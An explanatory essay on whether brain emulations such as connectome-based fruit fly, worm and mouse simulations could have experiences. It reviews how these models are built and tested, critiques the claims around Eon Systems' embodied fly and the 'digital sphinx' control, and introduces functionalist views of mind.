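# Whether Brain Emulations and Connectome-Based Simulations Could Have Experiences

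## What brain emulation is and what it means to ask whether one has experiences

Brain emulation is the attempt to copy a brain into a computer. Researchers scan the brain's structure, work out how its parts affect one another, and write a program whose simulated parts affect one another in the same way. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the engineering steps in detail, and people in the field still use its vocabulary. Brain emulation is popularly called uploading, though strictly an upload is an emulation of a particular person's brain that its makers intend to carry on that person's mind.

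Researchers have a handful of complete wiring maps of very small animals, and programs that use those maps to reproduce some of what the animals' neurons do. Nobody has emulated a mouse brain or a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human brain in a computer is "likely a few decades away".

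Philosophers have long asked whether such a copy could feel anything, and in September 2026 the question reached social media. Hobbyists had downloaded a newly published map of a fly's nervous system and were posting videos of "fly brains" playing Beat Saber and Doom. At least one Reddit user worried that somebody was torturing the fly. Mineault (2026) replied flatly in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that virtual fly brains are not conscious. To judge that reply, we need to know what the programs copy and what having an experience would require.

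### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that adds up signals from other cells and sends out its own signal when the sum crosses a threshold. This signal is a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, that travels along a thin fibre called the axon. When the spike reaches a chemical synapse, a junction with another neuron, it releases a substance called a neurotransmitter that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. An excitatory signal raises the voltage, making the next cell more likely to fire, and an inhibitory signal lowers it. Neurons also connect through electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells.

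A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. The data are mostly a large table of numbers, *A*, in which the entry *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, sometimes with a plus sign for excitation or a minus sign for inhibition.

The largest finished connectome, by number of neurons, is that of a male fruit fly. It covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. Making such a map kills the animal, or starts from a dead one. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into extremely thin slices. They photograph the slices with electron microscopes because the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres across. For the male fly, Berg, Beckett and colleagues ran seven microscopes for 13 months and produced a 3D image made of 160 trillion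 cubes, each 8 nanometres on a side (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025).

Software then traces the cells through the image. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe their Google team's method, in which a neural network starts from a single pixel and adds the other pixels that belong to the same object until it has filled in the cell. Separate software looks for synapses. In the male fly, a little under a fifth of its detections were false, and it missed a little under a fifth of the real synapses. Finally, human proofreaders split cells that the software wrongly merged and reattach branches that it lost. Proofreading is the slow part. Reconstructing the male fly took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Dorkenwald,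 Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, estimate that an earlier map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, took about 33 person-years.

A "complete" map here includes nearly every neuron but not every synapse. The software detected roughly 312 million synapses in the male fly, but only 40.1 percent of them have a proofread neuron at both ends. That is 125 million, the figure Januszewski and Jain give for the finished map. Most of the missing synapses are on fine twigs that nobody has managed to reattach. The losses are less damaging than they look, because two strongly connected neurons usually share many synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues think their own map, which has similar losses, catches nearly all connections of more than nine synapses.

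Other gaps matter more for running the map as a program. A count of synapses does not give each synapse's strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons. The female fly map omits electrical synapses because the images were too coarse to show them. A connectome-based simulation is a computer model that takes its wiring from a connectome and fills in the rest with guessed, borrowed or fitted values. These values can be drastic simplifications, as in one well-known fly model that gives every neuron identical electrical settings.

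The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, the brain of an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse brain about 70 million and a human brain about 86 billion, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of the 2025 survey. The larger brains have been mapped much less completely. Researchers have produced about ten connectomes of the worm. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. In a human sample of about the same size, proofreaders had finished 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

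Cost is one reason. The price per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to proofread than those of larval zebrafish.

### Simulation and emulation

"Simulation" and "emulation" mean much the same in everyday use, but Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish them. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics its internal causal dynamics. They took "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run software written for another by reproducing the original machine's inner operations.

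They also give a stricter version. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a system at time *t*, and *I* its input. The system moves to its next state by a rule, *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and produces an output *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs stay within a small margin of the first system's outputs. It emulates the first if its states also change by the rule *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this test would rule out emulating any brain, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start slightly different soon drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

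Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction. They count a model as an emulation only if it gets the brain's outputs right because its parts affect one another as the brain's parts do, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would have a trace of the memory if and only if the diarist's brain did.

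Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The model walks very much like a fly even though nothing inside it works like one, so good behaviour alone is not enough to make a model an emulation.

To make the term usable, Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum. A "minimal brain emulation" has to:

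- include approximately all the neurons
- take its wiring from an accurate synapse-level connectome
- represent the diversity of cell types
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single electrical unit without internal parts
- run on the timescale of spikes

The project has not quite settled how much counts as a whole brain. The minimum is 90 percent of the neurons in the report, but 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume on its website. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate emulation, and how accurately it predicts the real brain has to be measured separately.

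### Levels of detail

What counts as an emulation under these definitions depends largely on the phrase "at a chosen level". Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model represents |
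|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as modules, wired on the species' common plan |
| 3. Analog network population | Activity of neurons or groups of neurons, averaged over time |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each cell |
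| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

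In an informal poll of the small group of invited experts at the workshop, most thought an emulation would need a level somewhere from 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. The right level is still disputed. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum of point neurons and spikes, which corresponds roughly to level 4, the coarse end of the range most participants favoured.

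Whole-brain emulation assumes scale separation, which means that at some level the brain's large-scale behaviour stops depending on the exact details below. Computers have this property, so one can reproduce what a chip does by tracking its bits, without modelling the currents in its wires. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, nobody can predict the large-scale behaviour without also following the small scale. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if brains resemble turbulence in this respect, whole-brain emulation is not feasible.

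Whether a model counts as an emulation therefore depends on the level of detail required. The same fly model might count as an emulation at level 4 but, by the standard of level 6, as a simulation that leaves out the chemistry. So calling a model an emulation does not settle whether it has copied whatever produces experience in a brain.

The roadmap also ranks what an emulation might achieve. At the lower levels, a model shows basic brain-like activity, such as a state of sleep, or the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species. At a higher level, it resembles one individual brain more than any other. Near the top is "mind emulation", in which the model has subjective mental states of the same kind as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom note that this level assumes multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical materials can produce the same mental state, but they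 do not examine it. Zanichelli and colleagues also set consciousness aside.

Sandberg and Bostrom remark that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. That inference seems hasty, because a person who doubts that computers can feel may still expect a good emulation to talk and act exactly like the original, and would learn little from watching it do so.

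### Experience, sentience and moral patients

The usual definition of experience comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) that an organism has conscious experience if and only if "there is something it is like to be that organism", something it is like *for the organism*. For example, there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, but presumably nothing it is like to be a teaspoon. Experience in this sense, also called "consciousness", doesn't require language or the ability to think about oneself.

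This definition specifies what the question is about but provides no test for experience. Nagel argued that functional accounts of the mind fail to capture experience because they are all logically compatible with its absence, though functionalists reject this argument. If Nagel is right, even a full description of what an emulation does would leave open whether it feels anything.

Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. A creature that saw colours but never felt anything good or bad would have experiences without being sentient. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, such as a dog. Many people think sentience is enough to make something a moral patient, so whether emulations are sentient could affect how people should treat them. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity”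 Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, include moral status among the questions that a whole-brain emulation would raise.

### Three questions in one

To ask whether an emulation has experiences is to ask three things at once:

1. Did the original animal have experiences?
2. Does reproducing its brain's organisation suffice for experience?
3. Does this particular model reproduce the organisation that matters?

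"Organisation" here means functional organisation, the pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs. A model inherits experience from the brain it copies only if all three answers are yes. Someone who gave each answer an even chance, supposing the earlier ones to be yes, would give the model one chance in eight. (A program might also have experiences for reasons unrelated to any animal, but then its being a copy is beside the point.)

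The question is hard for different reasons depending on the animal. Humans clearly have experiences, but no model comes close to reproducing a human brain. The worm's wiring diagram has been available for decades, but it is unclear whether a worm feels anything. For the fly, it is uncertain both whether the animal has experiences and how well a model reproduces its brain.

Separating the questions also helps clarify what an argument has shown. Mineault notes that most of the fly demos whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and that the Beat Saber fly, overtrained on a single track, makes little use of what it sees. These are good reasons to deny that the demos reproduce a fly's organisation, but they have no bearing on whether a faithful copy of a fly would feel anything.

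There are three main views on whether organisation is enough for experience. Computational functionalists hold that carrying out the right computation is enough, whatever the material. According to integrated information theory, experience is the integrated cause-effect structure of a physical system, whatever software the system runs. Biological naturalists, in the sense relevant to emulation, hold that only living systems can have experiences.

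## What existing simulations of worm, fly and mouse brains reproduce

Researchers can partly check whether a model reproduces a brain's organisation by stimulating the model and the animal in the same way and comparing the results. Among models that cover nearly a whole brain, a fruit fly model has probably been checked this way most thoroughly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the wiring map of a female fly's brain into a running program and tested the program's predictions on live flies. In March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems attached the program to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly.

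### From a wiring map to a running program

The program contains all 127,400 neurons that proofreaders had finished in the release of the map the team used. It starts from the connectome's table of synapse counts, *A*. Counts alone don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, so the team used software that predicts each synapse's neurotransmitter from the electron microscope images. They then gave every neuron a single sign, *s<sub>j</sub>*, which is −1 (inhibitory) if more than half of the neuron's output sites appear to release GABA or glutamate, and +1 (excitatory) otherwise. About 7 percent of the fly's neurons appear to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, chemicals that often adjust how other neurons respond. The model treats these neurons as ordinary excitatory ones.

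The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is the signed count multiplied by one number, *W*, which is the same for every synapse in the brain:

*w<sub>ij</sub>* = *W* · *s<sub>j</sub>* · *A<sub>ij</sub>*

Each cell is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model neuron that sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold. Two equations describe it:

*T* · d*v<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *g<sub>i</sub>* − (*v<sub>i</sub>* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)

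*τ* · d*g<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = −*g<sub>i</sub>*

*v<sub>i</sub>* is the voltage of neuron *i*, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the synaptic input still acting on it, in millivolts. When neuron *j* fires, *g<sub>i</sub>* jumps by *w<sub>ij</sub>* after a short delay and then fades. The voltage drifts towards *V*<sub>rest</sub> + *g<sub>i</sub>*. If it reaches the threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to the resting value, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

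| Quantity | Value, the same for every neuron |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, *V*<sub>rest</sub> | −52 mV |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV |
| Time constant of the voltage, *T* | 20 ms |
| Time constant of synaptic input, *τ* | 5 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Pause after firing | 2.2 ms |
| Weight of one synapse, *W* | 0.275 mV |

Shiu and colleagues took all of these values except *W* from earlier measurements and models. They chose *W* so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron for feeding fires at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They tuned only this number, against one known response, and contrast their approach with models that researchers train to perform a task, one of which has 734 free parameters.

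A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold 7 mV above its resting voltage. If the input stayed constant, the voltage would settle at *V*<sub>rest</sub> + *g*, so *g* would have to exceed 7 mV. At 0.275 mV per synapse, that takes 26 synapses' worth of input (7 / 0.275 ≈ 25.5).

Real input comes in brief pulses, and a pulse fades before the voltage can catch up with it. Suppose that *N* excitatory synapses each deliver one spike at the same moment to a resting neuron. Solving the two equations, with *t* in milliseconds, gives

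*v*(*t*) − *V*<sub>rest</sub> = (0.275*N* / 3) · (e<sup>−*t*/20</sup> − e<sup>−*t*/5</sup>)

The voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at 0.043*N* mV above rest, so reaching 7 mV takes *N* = 162 synapses. Sustained firing needs fewer synapses because the pulses overlap. At 100 spikes a second, each synapse contributes 0.14 mV on average, so about 51 would be enough.

Any single connection missing from the female fly map probably matters little in the model. One spike across a nine-synapse connection, about the largest the map is likely to miss, raises the next neuron's voltage by about 0.4 mV, far less than the 7 mV a resting neuron needs to fire. Many missing weak connections could still add up.

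No neuron in the model fires without input, because every neuron's baseline firing rate is zero. In each experiment, the team fed random spikes at a chosen average rate into selected neurons and recorded which others started to fire. They ran each experiment 30 times, simulating one second each time. Simulating one second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread.

### Feeding and grooming

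When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it sticks out its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the tube, so Shiu and colleagues used MN9 as the model's output for feeding. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head made MN9 fire. The MN9 on the opposite side fired faster than the one on the same side, which fits how a real fly curves its proboscis towards food.

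The result depended on the fly's wiring. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 with the weights shuffled at random among the connections. Many simulations of animal behaviour lack this important kind of control.

Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten correctly responded to sugar, and eight activated MN9. The model was less accurate about which types are necessary for the response to sugar. Experiments had found that five were, but silencing them in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than 20 percent, the team's criterion, for only three.

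In a broader test, the team activated 106 types of neuron in the feeding region of the brain using optogenetics, a technique that genetically alters chosen neurons so that light switches them on. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would activate MN9. Ten of the 11 made flies lift the proboscis, as did four of the 95 types predicted to have no effect.

The model's most persuasive result, which nobody had built into it, concerns Ir94e neurons. These taste neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work suggested that they attract flies to it. In the model, stimulating them suppressed MN9. When the team activated the same neurons in live flies, the flies became less willing to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. The model also correctly predicted that these neurons would not block the response to very strong sugar, whereas neurons for bitter tastes would block it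 completely.

The team had tuned *W* on feeding, so grooming, which uses different neurons, gave an independent test. Touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae set off a circuit that makes the fly brush its antennae with its front legs. The model identified members of all four cell types that experimenters had already placed in this circuit. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell in the circuit, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that the first group would excite the cell strongly and the second would hardly affect it, a difference that a simple reading of the wiring would have missed. Recordings from live flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

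### Two accuracy figures

Eon's founders have publicised two different accuracy figures for the model. In his announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, chief executive Andregg (2026) claims "91% behavior accuracy". His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote in a post, reprinted by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the model predicted motor behaviour at 95 percent accuracy. The figure in the paper is 91 percent, across 164 predictions. The 95 percent may come from the optogenetic test alone, where the model was right about 101 of 106 cell types.

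The 91 and 95 percent figures measure accuracy on specific predictions, such as whether a given type of neuron responds to water or whether switching it on moves the proboscis, not how much of a fly's behavior the model reproduces. All the predictions come from a few circuits for taste and touch. High accuracy was also easy to reach on the optogenetic test, because only 14 of the 106 cell types moved the proboscis and predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87 percent. The model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. Shiu and colleagues report 84 percent accuracy on the predictions outside this test, which is still striking for a model with one tuned number and identical neurons.

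The results don't depend much on the exact value of *W*. When the team raised or lowered it by 30 percent and adjusted the stimulation to compensate, accuracy fell only to 88 or 85 percent. The assumption that glutamate always inhibits matters more. When they made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the optogenetic test rose from 1 to 16 percent.

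The model's mistakes also seem to come from features of live brains that it leaves out. A type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in live flies but has no effect on MN9 in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron that inhibits the feeding pathway, so the team suspects that it triggers feeding by lifting that inhibition. Neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, so there is no inhibition to lift. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in live flies, but the model missed its role. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act outside synapses. When they disrupted a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea cells only, the flies fed as poorly as if Usnea had been silenced.

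Shiu and colleagues therefore expect the model to do badly wherever a circuit relies on constant background inhibition or on chemical signals that a wiring map omits, and they do not trust its absolute firing rates. The model does reproduce, at a coarse level, which neurons carry signals from taste or touch through to movement.

The model is a borderline case even by the lenient minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a brain emulation. It has synapse-level wiring and spiking point neurons, and it includes about 91 percent of the neurons in the finished map, which meets the project's 90 percent threshold but not its 95 percent one. The minimum also requires a diversity of cell types, which the model hardly represents because its neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

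### Eon's embodied fly

Eon's video shows a fly walking through a virtual sandpit towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post published two days after the announcement, describes the simulation's components. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues. (Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.) The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. It has 87 joints, and a physics engine calculates forces and contacts. Eon also added an existing model of the fly's visual motion pathway, which covers 64 cell types.

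The system runs in a loop with four parts:

1. Events in the virtual world switch on sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model computes its response over 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the rest of the body. It turns this activity into simple commands, such as "walk faster" or "groom".
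4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

Eon concedes that an exchange every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

Much of the simulated fly's behavior depends on the third step, which turns neuron activity into movement. Two types of descending neuron steer the fly, another sets its forward speed, and MN9 makes it feed. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they act in groups. The wiring map also doesn't specify how sharply the fly should turn when a steering neuron fires at a given rate, so Eon's engineers picked the values by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily" in their own words.

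NeuroMechFly's controllers, not the brain model, move the legs. Their developers had trained them to imitate the walking of real flies. Eon compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let us predict where the car will go without simulating its engine. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks after the video, points out that in a living fly the counterpart of the engine includes roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord. Eon's fly has none of these neurons. The essay argues that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

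That objection seems right about the video, but it doesn't apply to the earlier experiments. The model had no body when its feeding and grooming circuits passed tests against live flies. Adding a body that can already walk, groom and feed makes the result much easier to watch but adds little evidence about the brain model.

The flickering visual system in the video contributes even less. The program passes activity from the visual model into the brain model, but Eon Systems calls this activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Signals of an approaching object do excite neurons involved in escape in the brain model, but Eon has not yet given the body a way to flee.

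The company also acknowledges that its simulated brain has almost nothing corresponding to learning, hormones, or internal states such as hunger and arousal. A real fly that has just eaten reacts differently to sugar from a starving one, and a fly that has had a bad experience with a smell may avoid it next time. Eon's fly has no hunger, and its synapses never change, so it cannot form long-term memories. If feeling good or bad depends on states like hunger and its satisfaction, the model leaves out part of what sentience requires.

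Andregg nevertheless called the result "a real uploaded animal". He added that nobody knows what its experience is, and that Eon takes the possibility that it has experiences seriously enough to be working on a richer environment for it. Shiu was more cautious in his reply to critics in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said it was fair to call the system "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* quotes Andregg from The Verge as saying that uploading comes in different levels and is not "a binary concept".

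The essay objects that this definition would make any model that uses anatomical wiring a partial upload, including the one Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, and so the term would be uninformative. The essay's argument is the more convincing one. An upload has to copy a particular individual, but Eon's fly combines the wiring of one fly with a body scanned from another and a gait trained on still others, and nobody has tested whether it behaves more like the first fly than like any other.

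### The digital sphinx as a control

Critics also asked whether the fly's wiring affected how the simulated fly in the video behaved. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Outsiders could not easily check this because, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had published the code for its brain model, which was largely Shiu's earlier work, but not the code that connected the model to the body.

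About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe, Lawrence Hu and John Tuthill posted their answer, the digital sphinx, a simulated fly with a worm's connectome for a brain. They set the strength of each connection among the worm's 302 neurons from the number of synapses and the neurotransmitter, much as in the fly model. Then they connected this network to a simulated fly at both ends:

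- **From body to brain.** The fly's body has 148 sensors that measure the positions and movements of its legs and trunk. A fixed random formula mixed their signals and passed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, with no regard for what those neurons normally detect.
- **From brain to body.** An artificial neural network, called a decoder, read the worm's motor neurons and set the forces at 42 points in the fly's six legs.

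The team trained only the decoder and kept the worm's wiring fixed. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher score. Here the score depended on how closely the leg movements matched those of real walking flies. After training, the sphinx walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total, so the skill can hardly have come from the worm.

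Tuthill and his co-authors conclude that realistic behaviour is possible "without biological fidelity". They believe the worm's network only supplied the decoder with varied activity, and that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, though they did not test one.

The journal eLife published the paper with its reviews in August 2026. The eLife assessment calls the work "valuable" and the evidence for the basic claim "solid", but adds that more extensive analyses and a better description of the methods would strengthen it. One reviewer asked for the missing controls, such as replacing the worm connectome with a random network or a shuffled version. Two others suggested that the worm's wiring might have contributed after all. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their circuits can produce rhythms, and a decoder could turn a rhythm into steps. The paper attributes the rhythmic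 activity of the worm's neurons to feedback from the stepping legs. This counts against the reviewers' suggestion, but only the random-network test could settle it.

A reviewer also asked how the team would have known their model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly. They could not have known it from the walking.

The sphinx does not match Eon's fly exactly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon's post describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's account is right, its brain model contributes by selecting which ready-made behaviour to run, while the sphinx's decoder had to learn to produce walking from whatever activity the worm's neurons produced. In both systems, though, the ability to walk comes from outside the connectome.

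The obvious next experiment would be to shuffle the fly's wiring in Eon's embodied simulation. Shuffling almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9 in the original model, so the embodied fly would probably fail to feed. The effect on walking is much harder to predict. Even a successful experiment would leave most of the brain unexamined. Carboncopies, a brain-emulation nonprofit, argues that validating an emulation requires checking both its outputs and whether the activity inside its circuits matches known biological patterns.

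### Worm models

One might expect the best emulation to be of a worm, because its wiring diagram is much older than the fly's and its nervous system is much smaller. OpenWorm is an open-science project to model the animal in software, and in 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a model that joins the worm's brain, body and surroundings. The sphinx's rule for setting connection strengths comes from Zhao's model. The Allen Institute says that basic models now cover nearly all of the worm's neurons.

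The worm's nervous system is small but still hard to simulate. Most of its neurons do not fire spikes but pass on graded signals as their voltage rises and falls smoothly. A modeller therefore needs to know how strongly each cell responds to each level of input, which the wiring map does not show. Shiu and colleagues also cite recordings from worms in which activity spread in ways that the wiring alone predicted poorly. One of the eLife reviewers complained that the sphinx paper neglected decades of research on the worm and wanted it to explain why models of the animal had been "largely unsatisfying".

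### The male fly's brain and nerve cord

A newer connectome, from a male fly, could help fill the largest gap in Eon's system. The map that Shiu and Eon used stops at the neck, but the new one also covers the nerve cord, which turns commands such as "walk" into movements of six legs. In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) count 11,691 types of neuron in the new connectome and trace a complete route from the light-sensing cells of the eye, through several steps, to a neuron that helps control movement.

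A modeller could therefore use the fly's own nerve cord to drive a simulated body, instead of controllers trained to imitate walking. Mineault calls the addition of the cord a potential "game changer" for this reason, though he regards simulating the full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem. Brunton and Tuthill's group took a first step in 2025, when they used connectome simulations to identify a circuit that generates the fly's walking rhythm.

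The map still ends where the nerves leave the cord. To connect it to a simulated body, researchers must identify which muscle each motor neuron controls and what each sensory neuron detects. Tuthill and his co-authors say this has been done for only some of the thousands of cells involved. The simulated bodies also need more realistic muscles and joints.

The male and female maps differ, so a model of "the fly brain" is always a model of a particular kind of fly. Most neurons are the same in both sexes, but some exist in only one. Others, such as a type called AOTU012 that helps process sensory input, exist in both but connect to different neurons in each.

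### Mouse cortex on a supercomputer

Simulations of the mouse brain are much larger, but they rest on a different kind of data. Researchers at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and the Allen Institute built the largest so far with detailed neurons, ran it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, and presented it in November 2025. It covers the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer, with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). A whole mouse brain has roughly seven times as many neurons.

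The neurons in the mouse cortex simulation are far more realistic than those in the fly model. Each one is a branching tree of many compartments, and the program tracks the flow of ions and the voltage in every compartment, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*. This puts the simulation at level 5, electrophysiology, on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, while the fly model is at level 4. Simulating this detail takes so much computation that even Fugaku, which can perform more than 400 quadrillion calculations a second, took about 32 seconds to compute one second of cortical activity, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

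The mouse model's wiring is much less realistic than the fly model's. GeekWire reports that the team built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections across the mouse brain. Such data cover the kinds of cell in each region and the connections between regions, but not the synapse-by-synapse wiring of any one mouse. The result is a plausible mouse cortex rather than a copy of a real one, so it could not contain a particular animal's memories, for example, however finely it modelled each cell.

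The fly model, by contrast, has nearly exact wiring but crudely simulated cells. Nobody has yet combined exact wiring with realistic cells in a whole-brain simulation of either species.

The mouse model has also done less. The Allen Institute's animation shows the cortex at rest, with no body and no task. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the work, called it "a technical milestone" that makes larger models look achievable, which is mostly a claim about computing. The University of Electro-Communications lists "understanding cognition and consciousness" among the model's possible uses, alongside research on Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy. Scientists could use the model to study brain activity that accompanies consciousness whether or not the model itself has any experiences.

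Researchers have also modelled smaller pieces of the mouse brain, including a column of the visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the company Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, though nobody has yet mapped the wiring of one.

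## The view that the right functional organisation is enough

Functionalists hold that a program copying a fly's brain could share the brain's mental states, even though the two have almost nothing physical in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines the view as the doctrine that a mental state is the type of state it is because of the role it plays in a larger system, whatever the system's internal constitution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to mousetraps, which people can make out of nearly anything. If functionalists are right about experience too, reproducing a brain's functional organisation is enough to reproduce its experiences.

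### States defined by their causes and effects

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), explains the idea with a vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It takes nickels, worth five cents, and dimes, worth ten, and it has two internal states:

| Coin | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, moves to S2 | Gives a Coke, moves to S1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, moves to S1 |

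The table fully defines the two states. S2 is whatever condition the machine enters when it receives a nickel in S1, and in which one more nickel buys a Coke. That condition could be the position of a lever, the charge on a transistor or a note in a clerk's book. Nobody thinks the machine wants anything, but the simplest form of functionalism defines people's mental states in the same way, so that being in pain is being in a certain state defined by an enormously larger table.

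Under Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, an emulation has in effect the same table as the brain it copies. If the table settles which experiences a system has, a perfect emulation of someone with a toothache also feels one.

Functionalists can still disagree about whether a computer can have the right organisation. Computational functionalists think it can, because they think the organisation that matters is a computation. On their view, as Schwitzgebel (2026) puts it in *AI and Consciousness*, whatever computation is enough for experience in us would also be enough in a machine. They need to explain what it takes to carry out a computation, since in a loose sense even an acorn falling from a branch subtracts one from the number of acorns on it.

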